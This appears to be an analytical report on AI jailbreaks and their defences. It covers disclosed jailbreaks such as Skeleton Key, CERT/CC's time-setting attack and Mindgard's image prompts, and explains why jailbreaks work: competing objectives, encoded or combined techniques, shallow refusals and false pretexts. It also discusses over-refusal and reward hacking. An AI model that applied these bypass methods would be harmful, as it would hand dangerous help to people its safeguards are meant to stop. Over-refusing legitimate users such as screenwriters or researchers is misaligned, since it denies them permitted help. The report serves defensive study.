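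An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked staff with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, half of them with ChatGPT and half without. The table shows uplift in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts by a standard method:

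| Trial and task | With AI | Without AI | Uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1 (−10 to +7) |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | +40 (−16 to +73) |

Every interval includes zero. In the pilot, if AI made no difference, a lead at least this large for the AI group would still occur about a quarter of the time, and experts helped people who got stuck. The larger trial's main result was that the AI group completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the internet group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The result is more informative in percentage points, because an uplift of more than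 about seven points would be hard to reconcile with it.

So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. AI probably helped somewhat, mostly by getting people started.

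Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills best by watching.

But poor manual skill explains only some of the failures. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the notebooks and chat logs for one of the tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. Only 33 of those used the right ones, 29 also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. Earlier scoring had credited 56 people with the right materials, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. Much of the difficulty arose before the manual work, because the models often gave wrong advice on a choice that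 someone could make entirely at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

AI has helped novices more when the whole task is on a screen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) as those with only the internet on eight sets of biology questions. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but in the Massachusetts trial five people completed the core tasks without AI.

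### Three separate chances

For a jailbreak to lead to a finished piece of work, the model has to answer, the answer has to be right, and the user has to be able to carry it out:

P(success) = P(model answers) × P(answer is right) × P(user can carry it out)

Each chance assumes that the earlier ones have come good. The reanalysed task gives rough values for the last two. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 (48%) worked from a correct plan, and 12 of those 29 (41%) carried it out. The first row of the table uses these numbers and assumes that the model always answered. The other rows are invented, apart from the 7.7% tax:

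| Situation | Model answers | Answer is right | User can do it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 models without classifiers | 100% | 48% | 41% | 20% |
| A more accurate model | 100% | 90% | 41% | 37% |
| The same model, jailbroken half the time, with a 7.7% tax | 50% | 83% | 41% | 17% |
| The same, with much harder manual work | 50% | 83% | 5% | 2% |

An attack success rate measures only the first chance and the jailbreak tax affects only the second, so neither is enough to show how dangerous a jailbreak is. In the third row, refusals reduce the overall chance of success far more than the tax does. But a user who can retry after a refusal may raise the 50% chance of getting an answer towards 100%, though retrying does not make up for a user's lack of skill.

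The 41% is uncertain because people who found the right plan may have been more capable than the rest. If so, giving everyone a correct plan would produce fewer successes than shown in the second row. The 20% isn't the uplift, because the internet group completed this task slightly more often than the AI group did.

The values also depend on who is asking. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. That would raise both the second and third chances. Both laboratory trials excluded people with much laboratory experience, so they can't show how much a jailbroken model would help a disaffected biology graduate.

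Even a large uplift in the laboratory would help with only part of what an attack requires. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the Massachusetts trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

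## Why blocking one prompt leaves its variants working

A developer who learns of a working jailbreak can often block that prompt within weeks, but blocking everything similar is much harder. Three disclosures between 2024 and 2026 show how companies responded to reports of a jailbreak. In the latest case, the people who found the jailbreak also tried again after each fix.

### Three disclosures and the responses

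The earliest example is from June 2024. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (Russinovich, 2024), by the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, described a method that worked on seven models from six companies. The method used several messages and combined a research pretext with a request about the model's own rules. In tests that April and May, all seven models complied fully on subjects from explosives to self-harm, adding only a warning, though GPT-4 resisted unless the request appeared in the system message. This message contains background instructions that a product's maker writes and ordinary users can't normally reach.

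Microsoft told the other companies about the attack before publishing it. It also updated its Copilot assistants and used filters on its cloud service to detect this type of attack. It mostly advised customers to add protections around the model, such as screening prompts and answers. It didn't report a second round of tests, so its account doesn't show how well the fixes worked on reworded versions of the attack.

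The second disclosure came from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which catalogues software flaws with support from the US cybersecurity agency. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), catalogued as VU#733789, describes a jailbreak that Dave Kuszmar found. Setting a conversation in a past century could bypass GPT-4o's restrictions. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note on 30 January 2025, after OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

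When CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the user's prompt for violating the usage policies and then answered it, several times in a row. One safeguard had flagged the request, but this apparently didn't stop the model from responding.

On 6 March 2025, five weeks after that publication, CERT/CC notified OpenAI and other companies of two more jailbreaks. Kuszmar had also found one of these, which again relied on an imaginary setting. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) listed eight affected services for Kuszmar's jailbreak and seven for the other. For each jailbreak, almost the same wording worked on all the affected services. Several companies altered their services. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. That description is fair but not reassuring, because a company can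 replace a faulty component more easily than it can change how a model responds to stories.

The third case involved images, but it shows repeated fixes most clearly. In early May 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, examined a popular prompt for making odd images with ChatGPT. After Mindgard changed a word or two, ChatGPT produced graphic images of sexual violence and injury, although the prompt did not ask for them. Mindgard alerted OpenAI that month and got an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. OpenAI added further safeguards in June after the BBC contacted it, but small changes to the prompt still worked.

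Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July, reported that a follow-up audit still found the problem. Mindgard suspects, without inside knowledge, that OpenAI added a simple classifier and left the model unchanged. The same prompt also worked on Grok, whose developer Mindgard had alerted on 12 June. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios reporters tried it, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can succeed.

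Mindgard sells this kind of testing, and it published no success rates for its jailbreaks. If a fix had cut the success rate from 90% to 5%, Mindgard would still have had examples to show. Its evidence therefore proves that the fixes were incomplete, but not that they were useless.

### A learned tendency instead of a line of code

If an online shop's checkout program accepts negative quantities, a customer who orders minus two lamps receives a payment. A programmer can add a line that rejects any quantity below one, which blocks every negative number, including those nobody has tried yet. Software patches can also be incomplete, but the programmer can read the code and work out which inputs reach the faulty part.

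A chatbot's refusal is a tendency that the model learned from examples. It is spread over billions of numerical parameters, with no single line that anyone can read or replace, so the developer can only test how far it extends. Users can also word the same request in many ways. If ten words in a prompt each have three suitable versions, the prompt has 3^10, or 59,049, variants, even before the user changes the order or the story. A filter that matches the exact text stops only one of them, while a filter that matches the theme stops more but also blocks people who use the theme innocently.

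The developer can't fully predict where the weak points will be, even with complete control of the training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models. They trained three models on each of 25 collections of data, then put each one through the same safety training in two separate runs. The training runs on the same data differed only in chance details, such as the order of the text. The researchers then sent each model about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and scored how closely the models' patterns of failure matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

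| What two models had in common | Match between their failures |
|---|---|
| Same original training run, safety training repeated | 0.984 |
| Same data, different training run | 0.811 |
| Different data and different training run | 0.779 |

Changing the chance details of training therefore altered the pattern of failures far more than changing the data did. After a new training run on the same data, the jailbreak template that had worked best remained the best in only 27% of comparisons. By contrast, a program built twice from the same code would normally have the same bugs both times. Developers therefore can't assume that the most effective jailbreak on an old model will also be the most effective on a new one.

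Despite these differences, the prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run about 93% as often. This is consistent with CERT/CC's finding that the same wording worked on eight services. The choice of data also strongly affected how often a model failed overall. Chang and colleagues tested models with at most one billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger.

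### When helpfulness competes with safety

The best-known explanation of these failures predates all three disclosures. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes, the first of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a jailbreak can create a situation in which the first two objectives favour answering and only the last favours refusing.

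The researchers tested this idea on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from AI companies' own safety tests. In one technique, they added instructions restricting how GPT-4 could phrase its reply, and it gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests. It gave none when they reversed those instructions. The requests were the same both times, so the instructions must have made the difference.

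Wei and colleagues argued that a bigger model wouldn't solve this, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. The method used to train GPT-4 rewarded the model for answers people preferred but penalised it for moving too far from its original text predictions, so part of the training worked against safety even during safety training.

The effect of claiming a research purpose in Tech Against Terrorism's 2026 benchmark fits this account, but it has another possible explanation. The model may treat the claim as evidence that the user is honest, with no conflict between two goals. Developers could address a conflict of goals by training the model more strongly against harm, but to correct a mistaken judgement about users, they would need to train it to give unverified claims little weight.

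The explanation is also less settled than its frequent use suggests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a hypothesis and found that researchers don't understand well enough why particular safeguards fail. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their ideas only indirectly because they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude.

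### Abilities that outrun safety training

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a vast range of text, but developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to refuse. It can therefore understand some requests that look nothing like those examples, and it may answer them as if it had received no safety training.

Greater ability can make a model more vulnerable to encoded requests. When Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a standard computer encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, but GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. Zhu and colleagues saw a related pattern in 2026, when stronger Claude models deciphered disguised questions that weaker ones could not.

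The same study shows that training a model against one type of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked. The role-play training also made Claude refuse a harmless test question when it came with a role-play.

Combining techniques produced harmful answers to more requests than using them separately. On Claude v1.3, three techniques used alone obtained harmful answers to 0%, 16% and 38% of the requests, so trying them one after another could have succeeded with at most 54%. Using all three in one prompt succeeded with 66%, so Claude must have given harmful answers to some requests only when the techniques were combined. Ten techniques can be used alone or together in 1,023 ways, and a developer who tests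 each technique separately covers ten of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported further support for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, in which techniques that a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

Safety training has improved a great deal since 2023, though, and now covers many more ways of disguising a request. GPT-6 Astra resisted nearly all the biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's test, most of which had worked on its predecessor. OpenAI had produced those prompts to defeat earlier models, so new prompts designed to defeat Astra might work better.

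The same model did much worse on Vals AI's drone pictures, where a game story overcame most of its refusals. Its resistance to disguised biology requests evidently didn't extend to this subject. Mismatched generalisation now seems to appear more as gaps between subjects than as a general failure to handle jailbreaks.

Wei and colleagues recommended that safety mechanisms be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter will miss requests it can't interpret. The language-model classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic now use follow this principle.

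### Refusals that depend on the opening words

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

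One experiment used versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma that had received no safety training. They gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful requests, respectively. When the researchers began the models' answers with a short apology, those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to help. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to start with an apology.

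The researchers then compared the trained and untrained models, token by token, on harmful answers. The models differed strongly at the beginning of the answers and much less later. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

Qi and colleagues traced this to how developers train refusals. People who write example answers don't normally give half of a dangerous recipe and then refuse to continue, so the model has no such example to copy. When a model learns from scores on its own answers, it soon opens almost every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to learn to stop.

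Users of an ordinary chatbot can't write the beginning of its answer for it, but a pretext can have a similar effect. The natural first line of a film scene is a title or a description of a room, and once the model has written that, it may have passed the point at which its training would have produced a refusal. A rough formula separates the two stages:

P(harmful answer) = P(the opening isn't a refusal) × P(the model doesn't stop later)

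Suppose a pretext raises the chance that the model starts to comply from 2% to 40%. If the model then stops partway only 5% of the time, the user gets a harmful answer in 38% of attempts. If better training raises the chance of stopping to 80%, the user gets one in only 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why being able to refuse after starting to answer would help against many pretexts at once, including new ones.

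Later work suggests that safety training can reach deeper into an answer. Qi and colleagues had already extended its reach by training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the effect of standard training still fades after the opening, while training in stages made harmful text less likely throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, staged training suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, averaged over three models.

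*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that models often detect harm even when their answers don't reflect it. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal activity at that point. The signs that the model had detected harm became clearer further into the answer, and the researchers could use them to restore a refusal. A shallow refusal is therefore partly a failure to use information the model already has, which is more hopeful than if the model hadn't detected the harm.

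Deeper refusals help most when the answer is dangerous in itself, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and less when the same answer can be used for good or harm. For example, a half-written list of the devices on an office network contains no evidence of whether the person who asked for it works there.

### A true and a false purpose in the same words

That points to a third cause, which better training can't remove. The owner of a locked shed and a thief can both ask how to open the padlock and say that the shed is theirs. If neither has written anything else, the model receives identical input, and its chance of helping must be identical too:

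P(help | this text, honest user) = P(help | this text, dishonest user)

Training can raise or lower both sides of this equation, but it can't separate them. Claims of permission in computer security have the same problem. A developer can choose only how often to help everyone who sends that text, and the sensible choice depends on how many of them are lying and how much is at stake. Let q be the share who lie, B the benefit of helping an honest user and H the harm of helping a dishonest one. Answering does more good than harm if

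(1 − q) × B > q × H

If one sender in 200 is lying, the model should answer as long as the harm from answering a liar is less than 199 times the benefit of answering an honest sender. That may well be true for many everyday questions, but it would not be true for a question whose answer could help someone kill thousands of people, even if almost everyone who asked it were honest.

Lies are easier to detect in a long conversation, because a liar has to keep the story consistent. The attacker in the OALABS case revealed his intent by asking how to make money from stolen data. A better model should notice such contradictions more often, so training can still help catch careless liars. But a careful liar can send exactly what an honest person would send, and telling them apart then requires information from outside the conversation, such as the user's verified identity.

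### Training for the same response

Consistency training attacks the other causes more directly than a block on one prompt does. It teaches a model to give a disguised request the response it would give to the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main method has four steps:

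1. Take a plain harmful request that the model already refuses.
2. Write disguised versions of it, for example as role-play.
3. Send the model the plain request and save its refusal.
4. Train the model to give that saved refusal when it receives a disguised version.

The model writes its own example answers, so nobody else has to. This avoids two problems with older collections of example answers. If a developer changes its rules, a model trained on old examples still learns the previous rules, and examples written by a weaker model can make a stronger one worse.

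Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model to match its internal activity on the disguised request to its activity on the plain one. This worked as well as training on saved responses against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, but less well against jailbreaks.

Saved responses have a weakness of their own, since the model may memorise the particular disguises and refusals it saw in training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tried to avoid this by letting the model learn from answers it writes during the training. They start with two copies of the same model. One, the student, receives the disguised request and writes an answer. The other, the teacher, never changes. It receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token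 of the student's answer. The difference for each token is

δ = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

Suppose the student begins a film scene with a token it gave a 50% chance, while the teacher, which was given only the plain request, gives that token 1%. The difference in log probability is log(50), or about 3.9, and training makes the token less likely next time. If both copies give the token the same probability, the difference is zero and nothing needs to change. The student then writes a new answer, so training always works on its current mistakes.

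The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. The table shows the attack success rate with a fixed set of jailbreaks:

| Model | No consistency training | Saved responses | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% |

They then made the test harder by training a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attackers succeeded on about 97% of requests against the original models. With training on saved responses, the success rate was roughly 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B. With on-policy training, it was 0% and 1%, respectively. The paper gives inconsistent average defence rates for the older, saved-response method, with 87% in its summary and about 95% implied by its detailed results, but the on-policy method does better than either figure.

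These results are impressive because the attack adapts to its target, and blocking one prompt or adding a simple filter would probably not stop it. However, the results come from small models, and zero successes in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who kept trying could still get an answer.

### What consistency costs

Training on saved jailbreak responses cut gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on all three general tests, which covered graduate-level science, mathematics and following instructions. The on-policy version kept much more of its ability, but not necessarily all of it. When Han and colleagues trained the same model against sycophancy, the on-policy version stayed within about seven percentage points of its original scores, while the version trained with the older method lost 15 to 35 points. The tests didn't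 cover programming, long documents or the quality of conversation, where losses could also appear. On-policy training also needs more computing, because the student has to keep writing new answers and the teacher has to score them.

How well consistency training works also depends on the attack. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues compared four versions of it. Training on saved responses worked well when an attacker supplied the start of the model's answer or used examples to draw it into a persona. Methods that acted on the model's internal activity either failed against those attacks or suppressed harmless behaviour as well as harmful behaviour.

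Consistency training may also have side effects. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven consistency methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success, but they made sycophancy worse. Irpan and Han found that sycophancy improved, probably because they paired each biased question with a neutral one that the model handled properly. Models that already misbehave may have no good response to copy.

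Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a dangerous request with a pretext as it would to the plain request, so it helps only if the plain request already gets the right response. Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked drone targets without any pretext, so this training would mostly teach it to keep marking them.

### Contexts that should change the answer

Consistency training also treats the added context as irrelevant, but it is often relevant. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the plain prompt is a request for a script that would trick people into revealing personal information. The disguised version is a request for a film scene in which a scammer does this to a victim. The model trained with the older method wrote the scene. The on-policy model refused, and the researchers count that refusal as the better result.

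The method seems to go too far here, because an honest screenwriter would have received the same refusal. Films about fraud are common, and a scene can show how a victim comes to trust a caller without giving a thief a script that works on strangers. The context changed both what the user was asking for and why. A refusal would be easier to defend if the scene contained a complete, reusable script, but the model could instead write a scene that leaves out the working details.

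A useful test is whether the answer would still be dangerous if someone took it out of its setting and gave it to another person. Working bomb instructions are as dangerous in a screenplay as in a manual, so a chatbot should respond to a request for them the same way with or without the film framing. A character who only mentions building a bomb gives the reader nothing to use, so in that case the framing should change the response. Developers would need to train on pairs of prompts, with and without the framing, for both cases, rewarding the same response to both prompts in the first case and different responses in the second.

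In one example from Han and colleagues' own paper, the answer must change with context, because a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes is fine for an adult but a choking hazard for a 20-month-old. The team trained models to mention such hazards unprompted by giving the safety fact to the teacher model but not the student. A model that had learned to ignore details about the user's situation would do worse in such cases. Even this training made Llama 3.1 8B somewhat too cautious, and its score on similar but harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1.

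Developers can check whether jailbreak training has made a model refuse harmless requests by putting such requests into the disguises they trained against, for example by asking for a film scene about a family dinner. Claude v1.3 failed in this way when it refused a harmless question in a role-play. A defence score based only on harmful requests would miss this failure, and a model that refused every screenwriting request would get full marks.

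## Filters, account bans and verified access

A model that refuses more disguised requests may also refuse more screenwriters, so developers also use safeguards outside the model. A classifier can block an answer that refusal training failed to prevent, and a developer can retrain the classifier without changing the main model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explained how Anthropic builds and tests such filters.

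### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the classifier should allow and block. In a chemistry example, the rules allow a list of common medicines but forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests on both allowed and forbidden subjects, and answers them.
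2. Software translates and rewords these examples and puts some of them into known kinds of jailbreak.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones.
4. Anthropic trains one classifier on prompts and another on answers, and adds many harmless examples to reduce false alarms.

The answer classifier rescores the answer after every token, so it can cut it off partway through. This helps when a model's refusals are shallow, because the classifier keeps scoring even after a pretext gets the model past its opening words.

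Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One entry seemed to succeed, but a software fault had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the response.

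The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased the refusal rate on Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Since the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points come from different versions, they don't show that either version was both that strong and that unobtrusive.

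Attackers later found that they could scatter a request through harmless text, or have the model answer in coded terms, and a classifier that saw only the prompt or only the answer could miss the meaning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other, relative losses (the "jailbreak tax") of 34% and 56%. The researchers worried that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

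Their new system judges each answer together with its prompt. To save computing, it first scores every exchange with a probe, a small calculation on internal activity that the main model produces anyway. Only about 5.5% of exchanges go on to a full classifier, whose score the system combines with the probe's. The table compares this final system with three earlier designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

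| Design | Attack prompts | Serious jailbreaks | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompts and answers judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Answers judged with their prompts | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, full classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

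The saving in computing is large and well supported. The drop in refusals is smaller than the paper's comparison of 0.05% with 0.38% suggests, because Anthropic's newer build of the older design already refused only 0.073%. The evidence that the final system resists jailbreaks better is also weak. If it were no better than the older design, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 prompts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Still, nobody in 1,736 hours found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in at least half the normal detail. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

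### The subjects that filters leave out

Both Anthropic papers deal only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's classifiers cover biology, chemistry and computer security. Many other kinds of harm get weaker protection or none, and no classifier blocked any of Vals AI's requests to mark targets in drone pictures. One reason for the gaps, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is that a filter is easier to build for subjects with few innocent uses, because it can block more without getting in honest users' way.

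Computer security has many innocent uses, a problem Anthropic ran into in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the US government restricted the model three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. According to the network-security company F5, Anthropic complied but disagreed, arguing that every deployed model has narrow jailbreaks and that one of them did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users.

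The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. When the classifier detects an attempt to find software flaws or write code that exploits them, it passes the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer who triggers it by mistake therefore still gets an answer. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of tests and also catches some legitimate coding requests. Anthropic already knew about that technique, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to how the classifier handles new ones.

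### One harmful conversation in a hundred thousand

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

The filter flags about 10,100 conversations in all, and the chance that any one of them is harmful is

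P(harmful, given a flag) = 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

That may be acceptable for automatic blocking. The filter interrupts one harmless conversation in 1,000, and most of those users can reword the question or look elsewhere. This is a minor inconvenience compared with the benefit of stopping 95 conversations about a weapon that could kill thousands.

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about pathogens, though, so false alarms fall mostly on the few who do. If 1% of the harmless conversations produced all 10,000 false alarms, the filter would interrupt one in ten of those conversations. A company can therefore report a tiny overall refusal rate while its filter blocks CDC staff during an outbreak.

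Human review is much harder to justify at this rate. If each flagged conversation takes five minutes to read, finding the 95 harmful ones would take about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts. A reviewer would see roughly one harmful conversation a day among nearly 100 false alarms, and could easily start dismissing flags without reading them properly.

A second automatic check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms reviewers read. Suppose it keeps 95% of the harmful conversations that reach it and clears 98% of the false alarms. About 90 harmful and 200 harmless conversations remain, so nearly a third of what reviewers read is harmful, and they can finish in three shifts. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Two classifiers trained in the same way might both mistake a toxicology lecture for a poisoning plan. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak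 attempts, a probe's scores matched a full classifier's scores less closely than two full classifiers' scores matched each other, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a full classifier.

### Judging the answer instead of the stated reason

OpenAI has also changed what the model itself learns to judge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in ordinary refusal training. Given two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks, OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. The details would have been equally useful to a bomb-maker in both cases, so the refusal depended on the wording rather than the danger.

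With safe completions, the model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within the rules. It can answer in full, give a general answer without the working details, or decline and suggest something safer. During training, one grader scores the answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, a full answer to a borderline question might score 1 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so it might also earn 0.1. A general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of answer.

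OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and compared the model with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5's share of safe answers was nine percentage points higher than o3's, and its safe answers were more helpful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's answers that broke the rules carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so safe completions may not account for all of this improvement. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was again safer on dual-use prompts and slightly more helpful. On biology, it was no safer than the other model but was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison on requests about illegal activity, outside reviewers rated its answers safe 90% of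 the time, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found its answers more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's more helpful in 30%. The comparison of the smaller models gives clearer evidence of a gain in helpfulness than of a large gain in safety.

This training ought to make pretexts less useful, because a claim to be a researcher doesn't make working instructions safer to hand out. The model should also refuse anyone who states a plan to do harm, even if the information is otherwise allowed, though a user who hides such a plan can still get the general answer.

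Judging the answer works poorly when the danger depends on who receives it, as with the list of devices on the dental practice's network. It can also fail when a user splits a harmful project into small questions, because each answer may be safe on its own.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol at both answering unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. In biology, however, it was not better at avoiding needless refusals.

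### Several flags on one account

Account monitoring gets more out of a weak signal by adding flags together. Take the filter from the example above, and an attacker who keeps trying until one attempt gets through. Each attempt has a 5% chance, so on average the attacker collects 19 flags before the first success:

P(at least three flags before a success) = 0.95^3 ≈ 86%

If each conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an innocent user has about a one in 6,500 chance of being flagged three or more times in 100 conversations. A company that reviews accounts after the third flag would therefore examine most attackers who keep trying and very few other people. It would catch fewer attackers who succeed on their first attempt, and it would still review toxicologists, whose false alarms cluster because they keep asking about the same subject.

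This is one reason a filter can be worth having even if attackers eventually get past it, though an attacker who buys a jailbreak that works the first time won't trigger any flags.

A ban is a weak penalty when a new account is easy to get. Companies can look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, but someone who is careful or has money can avoid leaving them. A ban still interrupts the attacker's work and removes their conversation history.

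The police would receive about 106 conversations for each harmful one if a company reported every flag in the example. That is a good reason to report only credible dangers, as OpenAI says it does. But a false alarm is much less likely when a user has many flags, so it is a weak reason not to report that user.

### Help reserved for vetted users

Verified access addresses a problem that no filter can solve, which is that honest and dishonest users can send the same words. OpenAI says in its material on GPT-5.6 that it can "reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders", and presents this as a way to release the model widely without giving everyone the same help. Anthropic goes further for a smaller group. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, it offers trusted organisations Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable 5 without the safeguards.

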